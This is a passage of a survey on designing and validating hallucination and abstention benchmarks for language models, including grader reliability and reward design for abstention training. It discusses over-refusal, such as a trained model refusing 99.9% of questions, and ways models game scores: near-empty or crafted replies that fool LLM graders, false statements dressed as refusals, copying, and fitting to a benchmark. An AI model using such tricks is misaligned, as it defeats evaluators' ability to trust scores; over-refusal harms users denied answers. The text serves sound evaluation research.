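*VERISCORE* (2024) sets K separately for each subject area, as the median number of claims in the responses of all the models tested. This saves the designers from picking a number, but it makes each model's score depend on how much the others write. If an evaluator added several wordy models and the median rose from 20 to 40, the score of the answer with 20 true claims would drop from 1.00 to 0.67. A developer could therefore lower a concise competitor's score by entering several wordy models. Designers can prevent this by setting K after a trial run and keeping it the same when new models are added.

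In some tasks, the request determines K. *Precise Information Control* includes a task in which the model receives a list of claims and has to write a text containing all of them and nothing else, so K is the length of the list.

For open questions, *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces the target number with a set of reference facts, which a program extracts from documents retrieved for the question. This measures recall against facts that matter to the answer, so truisms about Curie wouldn't raise it unless they were in the set. But a model gets no recall credit for an important fact that the retrieved documents don't mention.

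### Disqualifying vague answers

When a model answers from a supplied document, evaluators can check its claims against the document instead of the web. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues at Google did this in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), using 1,719 requests, each attached to a document of up to 32,000 tokens. They keep half of the requests private.

FACTS Grounding counts a response as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. This rule favors short responses even more than scoring by precision does. If each claim has an independent 99% chance of being supported, a two-claim response passes 98% of the time and a 40-claim response only 67% of the time.

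Jacovi and colleagues therefore disqualify responses that don't adequately address the request. In one of their examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this, but the response doesn't say what the challenges were. Three language models judge whether each response is eligible, and a response that all three judge ineligible counts as inaccurate.

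The table gives the average scores for the top five models before and after this step.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% |

Of the nine models tested, only the two Flash models at the top changed rank, swapping places. Their scores were within each other's margin of error both before and after, so the swap means little.

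The effect may be small because few responses were evasive, but the filter is also very lenient. In a trial on 450 labelled responses, GPT-4o appears to have caught only about 19% of the ineligible ones. All three judges must agree to disqualify a response, so the combined filter can't have caught more than that. Jacovi and colleagues chose the unanimity rule to keep the benchmark focused on grounding while removing the worst responses. A model trained to be moderately vague would probably pass the filter.

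*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) updated the benchmark with better judges. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Ineligible responses still count as inaccurate, but the main results table gives only final scores, so it doesn't show whether disqualification affected the ranking.

### Answer rates and summary lengths

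Vectara, an AI company, runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries of articles contain hallucinations. The company's own detection program scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's paper on the project, acknowledges that identifying hallucinations accurately is still difficult for such programs.

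Vectara doesn't count refusals to summarise in a model's hallucination rate, but it also publishes the model's answer rate, which is the share of articles it properly summarised, and the average length of its summaries. The table shows the top six models on the original leaderboard as of 12 August 2025, from a copy on Ecosyste.ms. The last column is calculated by subtracting both refusals and hallucinated summaries.

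| Model | Hallucination rate | Answer rate | Average words | Articles summarised without hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntGroup Finix-S1-32B | 0.6% | 99.8% | 86.9 | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 100.0% | 65.2 | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 0.8% | 99.7% | 61.5 | 98.9% |
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 100.0% | 79.5 | 99.2% |
| Vectara Mockingbird-2-Echo | 0.9% | 100.0% | 74.0 | 99.1% |
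| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 1.1% | 89.5% | 73.2 | about 88% |

Kimi-K2-Instruct is close behind the others on hallucination rate, but it failed to summarise about one article in ten. The answer rate shows this but doesn't affect the ranking. Ranking by the last column would put Gemini 2.0 Flash first by a tenth of a point and Kimi-K2-Instruct about ten points behind the other five.

The lengths don't suggest that any of these models scored well by writing very little, since the leader wrote the longest summaries. However, neither the answer rate nor the summary length would expose a model that copies. ThePrompt's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a newsletter article, points out that a model could copy parts of the source text and never make a mistake. A program that returned the first 70 words of every article would have an answer rate of 100%, an ordinary summary length and, if the detector worked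 properly, a hallucination rate near zero. Vectara could run this program as one of its trivial policies and publish the result. It could also report how much of each summary is copied word for word, although some copying is normal in a good summary.

### Listing the facts an answer needs

Copying, vagueness and padding become less useful if the evaluator decides beforehand which facts an answer must contain. The FACTS suite does this in its multimodal part, which has about 1,500 questions about images. For each question, people listed the relevant facts and marked the essential ones. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge.

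This requirement changes the leader. The table gives the share of responses that passed each test.

| Model | No contradiction | Coverage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.0% | 58.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 58.8% | 41.5% |

Of the 15 models tested, GPT-5 mini ranks first for avoiding contradictions but fifth once coverage also counts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rises from fifth to first. The leading models' margins of error overlap. Google, which makes Gemini, also runs the benchmark and benefits from the change, so the coverage threshold matters. Cheng and colleagues set it at half of the essential facts when they compared their automatic judge with human judgments. A different threshold might change the ranking, so designers should set it in advance, like the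 error penalty.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) picks a random entry from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific details. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, birthplace and children. Each correct detail earns a point, and a missing detail counts as incorrect, so a vague overview earns nothing.

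Before checking the details, the program compares the response with a description of the person or thing it is about. It labels the response aligned if the two are similar enough, hallucinated if they aren't, and abstained if the model declined to answer. Two small models were aligned equally often, but on the other questions they differed greatly in how often they abstained rather than hallucinated.

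| Model | Aligned | Hallucinated | Abstained | Hallucinated, excluding abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.80% | 30.00% | 31.20% | 43.64% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.80% | 58.67% | 2.53% | 60.21% |

Llama's hallucination rate is about half of Gemma's because Llama abstained on nearly a third of the questions. Robertson and colleagues take the models' equal alignment as a sign that they know about equally many topics. This may underrate Llama, because it might have been aligned on some of the questions it declined.

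The last column is the rate Robertson and colleagues report in their main results. Leaving abstentions out of the denominator narrows the gap from about 29 points to 17, but a model can still lower this rate by declining difficult questions. GPT-5 mini has the lowest rate of the 25 models, 7.69%, but it abstained on 49.67% of the questions. GPT-5 has a rate of 8.20% and abstained on only 10.07%.

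KGHaluBench's headline score combines correct details with credit for abstaining. An abstention earns one of the three possible points, so a model gains by answering only if it expects to get more than one detail right. The benchmark then adjusts the score for question difficulty. Llama scores 28.89% and Gemma 19.54%, and nearly all of this difference comes from abstentions. Based on the published rates, before the difficulty adjustment, correct details contribute about 18.4 points to Llama's score and 18.8 to Gemma's, while abstentions contribute 10.4 and 0.8.

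Rewarding Llama for this is reasonable, since it gave far fewer misleading answers for the same number of correct details. But the credit is so large that a program that always abstained would score about 33% before the adjustment, higher than six of the 25 models. Robertson and colleagues warn that abstaining too often makes a model much less useful.

### HalluHard and the problem of uncited claims

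HalluHard tests longer conversations. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. Except on the programming questions, the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. A judge then searches for the source, reads its full text where possible and checks whether it supports the claim.

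The table gives hallucination rates from February 2026 for two models with and without web search. Both models date from late 2025.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
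| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 with search produces incorrect information in nearly a third of cases, but that rate also counts true claims with a wrong citation and claims that the source only partly supports. On research questions without search, 38.6% of Claude's claims had a faulty reference and 83.9% had content that the reference didn't support. Without search, a model has to recall both the fact and its source. Fan and colleagues mention that GPT-5 models have hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, which needs no citations and covers better-known topics.

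The average also combines two units. In law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of claims that fail. In programming, it is the share of responses with at least one invented package, function or argument, so a longer program has more chances to fail and a response without code can't fail.

Abstentions never count as hallucinations. The program that extracts claims is instructed to skip hedges and expressions of uncertainty. It also skips statements without a citation, so a model could lower its rate by citing sources only for high-confidence claims. A model that declined every prompt would score 0% in programming and have an undefined rate (0/0) in the other three fields.

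Fan and colleagues recognise that a model can look more accurate by making fewer claims. As a safeguard, they check five randomly chosen claims from each response, or all of them if there are fewer than five. This stops long responses from dominating the total, but it doesn't penalise short ones. A response with two true claims has a hallucination rate of 0%, while one with 36 true claims out of 40 has an expected rate of 10%, whether the judge checks five claims or all 40.

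The number of claims checked shows whether a model scored better by saying less. Fan and colleagues report this number for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the legal questions, where the maximum was 1,500 (100 conversations, three answers each, five claims per answer). GPT-5.2 produced 1,267 claims with reasoning turned off and 1,477 at the highest reasoning setting, while its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%, so its better score didn't come from saying less. The main results, which cover 17 model configurations, would be easier to trust if they included this count for each one.

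In a separate test with 350 short questions, models abstained much more often than in the long conversations. They tended to abstain when a paper or artwork was invented, but often gave false answers about real, obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model's training data usually contains traces of an obscure work, which are enough to prompt a guess. A benchmark that tests abstention only with invented names would therefore make models look more careful than they are.

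## Checking the grader

All of these scores depend on the grading program sorting responses into the right categories. If it marks a wrong answer as an abstention, even a well-chosen penalty for wrong answers won't apply. Designers therefore need to test the grader as well as the models.

### How SimpleQA's grader sorts responses

SimpleQA's grader is a general-purpose language model with a long set of instructions. It receives a question, the reference answer and a response, and returns A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted. It doesn't look anything up, so a mistake in the reference answer leads to a mistake in the grade. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have faulty reference answers or are ambiguous.

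The instructions explain the grades with sample answers, most of them to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The table shows the grades for the less obvious cases.

| Response | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, with doubt | Names Malia and Sasha but would want to double-check | Correct |
| Wrong answer, with doubt | Suggests Betsy and Olivia and asks if that is right | Wrong |
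| Several candidates | Offers three pairs of names, one of them right | Wrong |
| Incomplete answer | "Malia" | Wrong |
| Incomplete answer that admits the gap | Names Malia and is unsure about the other child | Abstained |
| Refusal with a true statement | Can't answer, but says there are two children | Abstained |
| Refusal with a false statement | Doesn't know the names, but says there are three children | Wrong |
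| Approximate number that misses | "Around 100k" when the reference is 120k | Abstained |

Under these rules, a model can't hedge to keep a wrong guess from being marked wrong, because the grader marks an answer the same way whether or not the model expresses doubt. Listing several possible answers doesn't help either, as long as the grader follows its instructions.

The last row shows a weakness in the rules themselves. The grader marks "100k" as an error but "around 100k" as an abstention. Numbers make up about 15% of SimpleQA's answers. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues gave the grader an explicit range for numeric answers, such as 33.7586 to 33.8022 for the longitude of Lilongwe. When they added the ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

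Other evaluations use the same three grades but draw the boundaries differently. *Cortex* (2026) counts a reply as an abstention if it is too vague to make a factual claim. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025), a Korean benchmark modelled on SimpleQA, counts vague replies as wrong. The grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has to treat even a random guess as an attempt and ignore any expressions of doubt. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a response counts as not attempted if the grader fails to return a valid grade, so a wrong answer can go uncounted because the grader malfunctioned. Hallucination rates from these evaluations aren't comparable, even for the same model and questions.

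### False statements that look like abstentions

Haas and colleagues looked for weak points in SimpleQA's grader by having it grade each response ten times, on a setting that makes its output more random. They then read the responses whose grades varied most. Some contained the right answer plus extra information, or a number that was nearly right. Others were hard to classify as an attempt or an abstention.

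One hard case was a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department. The reference answer is seven. The model answered that the show never gives the exact number, only that he had been there for a very long time. If the reference answer is right, this is a false statement about the show, even though it sounds like a modest refusal. In another case, a model said it couldn't find a footballer in the databases it had access to. If the model had no search tool, that was a false statement about what it had done.

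Ko and colleagues revised the grader's instructions to stop models from getting credit for invalid refusals. Under the revised instructions, the grader marks a response wrong if it claims that no record exists when the information is documented somewhere on the web. The weakness was in the original instructions, so a more capable grader that followed them might still accept such claims as abstentions.

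The revised rule needs to distinguish "I don't know of any record", which can be honest, from "no record exists", which is a claim about the world. A grader that marks both as wrong would penalise real abstentions.

AbstentionBench defines abstention much more broadly. On questions whose answers change with time, its grader can count an approximate answer as an abstention if it includes a disclaimer about the model's limited knowledge. A model that added such a disclaimer to every answer could look careful while still guessing.

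Kalai and colleagues note that graders have sometimes accepted long incorrect responses, even in mathematics. A longer response gives the grader more chances to miss a contradiction. A confident tone is probably most persuasive when the grader has no reference answer to check the response against.

### Replies that win marks without answering

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a program could get top marks from some graders by returning the same irrelevant text to every request. The text was designed to influence the grader. The paper tested three benchmarks on which a language model judges the general quality of responses. The program had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

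Giving the grader a reference answer should make this harder, because the grader can then compare the response with it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) tested graders of this kind with ten near-empty replies that contained no answer, using five sets of questions, mostly on mathematics and general reasoning. The table shows the share of these replies that each grader accepted as correct, and each grader's agreement with human judgments of 500 ordinary responses. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

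| Grader | Accepted on average | Worst case | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with humans almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted about two-thirds of the near-empty replies. An ordinary sample of responses can't reveal this fault if it contains few near-empty replies. Zhao and colleagues found the fault only because a model they were training with this grader had started producing them.

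The results also varied with the subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the replies on a set that includes factual and commonsense questions, but 25.6% on a set of mathematics problems. These graders could only answer yes or no. SimpleQA's grader has a third category and can mark a near-empty reply as an abstention, so these rates shouldn't be applied directly to SimpleQA.

Zhao and colleagues trained a grader, Master-RM-7B, to fix the problem. To 160,000 graded responses they added 20,000 examples that contained only a response's opening sentence and were labelled as wrong. A larger version of the grader accepted 0.8% of the near-empty replies. None of the ten test replies appeared in the training data, so the graders had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But Zhao and colleagues focused on phrases that open a response and left those near the end for later work.

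They also tried simpler remedies, such as removing the question from the grader's prompt. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for near-empty replies from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions. They recommend removing the question for mathematics but not for general questions, where the grader often needs it to interpret the answer. Having the grader reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%. Choosing a larger grader wasn't a reliable solution either. Among the Qwen models that agreed well with GPT-4o's grades, the medium-sized ones accepted fewer near-empty replies than the largest.

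### How grading errors change the scores

Suppose a grader marks 5% of wrong answers as abstentions and makes no other mistakes, and two models each get 1,000 questions. Model A answers 300 correctly and 700 incorrectly. Model B answers 155 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 745. The grader marks 35 of A's wrong answers as abstentions, but only 5 of B's.

The table gives the scores the models deserve and the scores they get, in points out of 100 except for the hallucination rate.

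| Measure | A, deserved | A, graded | B, deserved | B, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30.0 | 30.0 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 100% | 95% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Score with L = 0.25 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 13.1 |
| Score with L = 1 | −40.0 | −36.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Score with L = 9 | −600.0 | −568.5 | −74.5 | −70.0 |

At a penalty of L = 0.25, A scores higher than B under this grader, although B should win. At the higher penalties, B stays ahead, but A still gains seven times as much as B. Each model's gain is the penalty multiplied by its number of hidden errors, so this fault helps the least reliable models most.

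An evaluator who knows what share of errors the grader misses can correct for it. The grader here misses 5%, so dividing model A's 665 recorded errors by 0.95 gives the actual 700. This only works if the rate holds for the model being tested. If model A phrased many of its false statements as polite refusals, the grader might miss 25% of its errors instead.

Graders also reject right answers, and this matters most for accurate models. To check SimpleQA's reference answers, Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers as wrong, but 15 of those were right. So 27% of the errors it recorded weren't errors, even though it had rejected only 1.6% of the right answers, assuming it accepted no wrong ones. For a model that is nearly always right, false rejections could likewise make up a large share of its apparent hallucinations.

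### Measuring the grader's errors

To find out how often a grader is wrong, people need to label a sample of responses without seeing its grades. Overall agreement is a poor summary of the results. In the invented example below, the grader and the human labels agree on 950 of 1,000 responses, or 95%.

| Human label | Graded correct | Graded wrong | Graded abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
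| Correct | 445 | 5 | 0 | 450 |
| Wrong | 5 | 470 | 25 | 500 |
| Abstained | 0 | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The grader misjudged 15 of the 50 abstentions, or 30%. It also marked 25 wrong answers as abstentions, which is 5% of all wrong answers but 42% of the 60 responses it marked as abstentions. A validation report should give the whole table so that readers can calculate both kinds of error rate.

The sample has to include enough responses with each grade. Wei and colleagues read 100 responses from each of SimpleQA's three grades and disagreed with the grader on only two of the 300, though they say this wasn't a formal study. Even with 100 responses per grade, if both disagreements were in the same grade, the grader's true error rate for that grade could plausibly be as high as 7%. Because the sample was drawn by grade, it shows what share of the recorded abstentions were real. To find out what share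 of all wrong answers the grader had recorded as correct or as abstentions, an evaluator would have to weight the results by the number of responses in each grade.

The sample should also cover every model, or at least every style of response, since graders may be less accurate on some phrasings than others. With four models and three grades, sampling 100 responses for each combination of model and grade would mean labelling 1,200.

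Human labels can be unreliable too. *VERITYGATE* (2026) describes a program that checks statements against structured data. Three people with computer science backgrounds judged 25 of the statements, deciding only whether each one mentioned any names or numbers missing from the evidence. On average, two raters agreed on 74% of the statements. Agreement between the raters and the program was also low, with a kappa between 0.00 and 0.30. With so few statements and so much disagreement between the raters, it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the program's errors. Evaluators should have several people label each response independently and settle their disagreements before comparing the labels with the grades.

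The trivial policies already test the grader with plain refusals and lists of candidate answers. Designers should add other replies whose correct grades are known, such as a refusal containing a false statement, a hedged wrong answer, a near-empty reply and text meant to influence the grader. They should test these replies on the benchmark's own questions and repeat the whole test whenever they change the grader or its instructions.

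A second grader from another developer can help find errors with less human reading, because people read only the responses on which the two graders disagree. Grading each response repeatedly with the same grader, as Haas and colleagues did, finds responses that it marks inconsistently. Neither method catches a mistake that the graders make every time, so people still need to check a random sample of the grades that agree.

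The results of these checks apply only to the version of the grader that was tested, with the same instructions and settings. Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA's instructions with GPT-4.1, while *SealQA* (2025) used SimpleQA's template with GPT-4o mini, so a check of one grader is weak evidence about the other. Designers should therefore keep the grader's version fixed and publish it with the full instructions and the rule for invalid grades.

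Benchmark designers should also publish the raw responses and grades so that others can regrade the responses. Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests, has its own version of the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that lets users choose the grader. In a run of this version with the original grader, Llama 3.1 8B correctly abstained on 51.1% of the unanswerable questions in the mathematics set adapted from MMLU, compared with 65% in the original results. The new run used at most 100 questions per dataset, so chance may explain part of the difference. Anyone with the responses and grades from both runs could check whether the model or the grader had behaved differently. If the questions are private, the designers can give this material to an outside auditor instead.

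### How AbstentionBench checked its grader

Kirichenko and colleagues took 300 responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The sample covered both answerable and unanswerable questions, and included responses that a first version of the grader had counted as abstentions as well as ones it hadn't. Three annotators labelled each response independently and discussed every disagreement. The researchers used half of the sample to improve the grader and the other half to test it.

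The table compares three models as graders. Precision is the share of reported abstentions that were real, and recall is the share of real abstentions that the grader found. The last column is the number of abstentions the grader would report for every 100 real ones in a similar sample, calculated as recall divided by precision, times 100.

| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Reported per 100 real |
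|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 80 |

The three graders are almost equally accurate, but Llama 3.1 8B would count about a fifth more abstentions than the other two. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it because it was the cheapest and had the highest recall. Its total is also closest to the true number, because the answers it wrongly counts as abstentions nearly offset the abstentions it misses. But these errors may not balance for every model it grades.

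This check is more careful than those reported for most benchmarks in this field, but it has gaps. Neither of the two models in the sample is a reasoning model, although one of the benchmark's main findings is that reasoning models abstain less. The sample also excludes the benchmark's mathematics and science questions. The grader receives a label showing whether the model should have abstained. It is told that the label may be wrong, but if it relied on the label anyway, it would tend to find abstentions where the label called for them. Withholding the label would be safer.

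### Grading a model from the same developer

Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the 20 models it graded. By its own grades, it abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 64% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 68% for the 405-billion one. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that size makes almost no difference therefore depends partly on whether Llama 3.1 8B graded its own responses as strictly as the other models'. The human-labelled sample can't be used to check this because it included none of Llama 3.1 8B's responses.

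A grader shows self-preference if it gives undeserved credit to its own responses or those of related models. It might make the same factual errors or score a familiar style more highly. A reference answer reduces this risk, but the grader still has to interpret hedges, near misses and vague refusals. Self-preference is difficult to measure because a good model's high ratings of its own answers may be deserved.

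In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded one OpenAI model and three competitors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first, with an accuracy of 71% to GPT-5's 49%, so any bias towards OpenAI wasn't strong enough to hide a large lead. A small bias could still affect the ranking of models with closer scores. With the scoring rule hidden, GPT-5's net score was three points higher than Grok 4's. GPT-4.1 could have created that lead by marking about 3% of GPT-5's wrong answers as correct and none of Grok 4's (calculated from rounded scores). Nothing in the results suggests that it did, but they can't rule it out.

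Zhao and colleagues' results include a possible sign of self-preference. All the responses in their comparison with human judgments came from Qwen2.5-7B. When this model graded its own responses, its agreement with humans (kappa) was 0.80, slightly lower than the 0.82 and 0.83 of two smaller Qwen models, although a larger model would normally be expected to do better. But the difference is small, and kappa doesn't show whether Qwen2.5-7B was too generous to itself or too harsh. Three larger Qwen models all reached 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90, so there is no sign of a strong bias towards models from the same developer.

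A direct test for self-preference would use answers that people have labelled as wrong. Suppose a grader accepts 4% of the wrong answers from its own developer's models and 1% of those from other models. If another developer's grader accepts 1% of both groups, self-preference is a likely explanation. If the second grader also accepts 4% of the first group, those answers are probably just harder to grade.

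The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a developer with no models in the test. Ko and colleagues' main results come close to this, because GPT-4o graded only models from other companies. Leaderboards that cover every major developer can't do this, but they can publish scores from two developers' graders side by side.

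## Detecting a model fitted to the test

Suppose a new version of a model raises its net score on a hallucination benchmark from −20 to 0, and the grader made no mistakes. The model may have learned to recognise when it lacks knowledge. It may instead have learned to refuse questions that look like the benchmark's, while still inventing answers to other questions. Or its training data may have included the benchmark's answers. Only the first change helps users, but all three could produce the same score.

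To detect a model fitted to the test, an evaluator can change the questions and see how the model's responses change. The table lists the expected result in each case.

| Change to the questions | Model that recognises gaps in its knowledge | Model that refuses the benchmark's style | Model that has learned the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | Abstains on the same questions | Abstains much less | Gets fewer right, if it learned the exact wording |
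| New topics | Abstains where it would be wrong | Guesses again, or refuses nearly everything | Gets fewer right |
| Easy questions in the benchmark's format | Answers them | Refuses many of them | Answers them |
| Unpublished questions of the same kind | Scores the same | Scores the same | Scores lower |
| Altered facts | Changes its answer or abstains | Still refuses | Gives the old answer |

### How abstention training can collapse

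Researchers often teach abstention with reinforcement learning. The model tries each question several times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts like the higher-reward ones more likely. A common version called GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question.

If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, an abstention can never score above the average of the model's attempts at a question. A guess sometimes does, so the model gradually stops abstaining. If the model always gets a question wrong, every attempt earns 0, so training doesn't favor abstaining there either.

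Rewarding abstentions can cause the opposite problem. A model that rarely finds the right answer early in training gets more reward by abstaining, so it abstains more often. Once it abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts get the same reward, and comparing them no longer improves the model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several teams have reported an "abstention trap" or a vanishing training signal. The paper presents its theory of these failures as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors.

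Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia. When the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and only 0.05 for a refusal, the trained model refused 99.9% of the test questions. The same training with no reward for refusing produced a model that got 49.3% right. The refusing model therefore received about a tenth of the reward it could have earned by answering.

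The collapse depended on the model's starting point. In other runs, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model (a "cold start"). It then refused 23.9% of the questions with a refusal reward of 0.2, and only 44.1% even with a reward of 0.8.

They also tried leaving the reward unchanged and mixing unanswerable questions into the training data, with refusal as the right response. The table shows how the resulting models did on the test questions. The figures for wrong answers are calculated by subtraction.

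| Unanswerable share of training questions | Right, from scratch | Wrong, from scratch | Refused, from scratch | Refused, after a cold start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 52.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 45.7% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 28.2% | 29.3% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 17.3% | 52.2% | 1.8% |

Training from scratch with 20% unanswerable questions raised refusals from 0.5% to 29.3% and cut accuracy from 0.472 to 0.425. The net score still improved, because wrong answers fell by 24 points and right ones by only 5. But raising the share of unanswerable questions to 30% removed slightly more right answers than wrong ones, which is little better than refusing at random. After a cold start, the same unanswerable questions had almost no effect. A developer can't predict from the training data alone whether a model will learn to abstain selectively, refuse too much or barely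 change.

### A reward that adapts to the question

Zhang and colleagues propose a reward for abstaining that varies by question. They estimate the model's chance of answering correctly, using a version that they haven't trained to abstain, and treat any chance below 5% as 5%. They then raise the chance to a power, which they call the "courage" factor, and subtract the result from 1 to get the basic reward for abstaining.

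With a courage factor of 0.2, abstaining on a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right scores 1 − 0.3^0.2, or about 0.21. Answering scores 0.30 on average, so the model should answer. If the chance is only 5%, abstaining scores 0.45 and answering averages 0.05, so the model should abstain. The break-even chance is about 25%, compared with 50% for a courage factor of 1.

The reward for abstaining also changes during training. It falls if the model abstains more often over a batch of questions than the estimates predict, reaching −1 if the model abstains on everything, and it rises if the model abstains too rarely. This is meant to keep the model from ending up always abstaining or never abstaining.

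The table compares some of the results after a cold start. The net scores are calculated from the published shares.

| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Refused | Precision | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% | 55.6 | 11.6 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 75.0% | 55.0 | 29.7 |
| Adaptive, courage 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% | 58.5 | 25.0 |
| Adaptive, courage 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% | 56.1 | 29.9 |

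The adaptive reward with a courage factor of 0.2 raised precision by about ten points and lowered accuracy by about two. Zhang and colleagues call this setting optimal because it has the highest harmonic mean of precision and accuracy, which is the same measure as SimpleQA's F-score. A courage factor of 1 has a better net score, and a fixed reward of 0.6 does almost equally well. Part of the adaptive reward's advantage therefore comes from a measure that encourages guesses that are unlikely to be right.

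Its advantage is clearer when training starts from scratch, where even the smallest fixed reward caused a collapse. With a courage factor of 0.2, the model got 45.9% right and refused 24.6%. But with a factor of 1, it refused 36.0% and its precision was 47.5%, lower than the 50.0% it reached with no reward for refusing. All these results come from one small model and one type of task.

### A three-level reward

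*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from SimpleQA's) used a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this with a two-level reward that also gives −1 to abstentions. The model was trained on factual questions from the CRAG dataset and could use retrieved documents.

Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B got 48.8% of CRAG's test questions right and 43.5% wrong. With the two-level reward, it got 60.3% right but still got 39.5% wrong and almost never abstained. With the three-level reward, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and abstained on 24.0%. Its net score was 5.3 before training, 20.8 with the two-level reward and 37.2 with the three-level reward.

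The three-level reward is the net score applied to single answers, so Wei, Yang and colleagues trained the model on the measure they then used to judge it. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this reward fixes the abstention threshold at 50% confidence, no matter how hard the question is. It proposes a reward for abstaining that ranges from 1 on questions the model always gets wrong to −1 on questions it always gets right. As with training on any single penalty, a model trained this way may score poorly under other penalties.

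TruthRL gives abstentions a reward of 0.5, on a scale where a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1. Zhang and colleagues' model learned to refuse everything at a tenth of that reward, but TruthRL's models did not, probably because they could already answer many of the questions before training, as Zhang and colleagues' model could after its cold start.

### Abstaining more or abstaining better

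When a model starts abstaining more, the evaluator should first check whether it has become better at choosing when to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) ran this check on Trust-Align, a pair of models that developers had fine-tuned to abstain. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter model abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before fine-tuning, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

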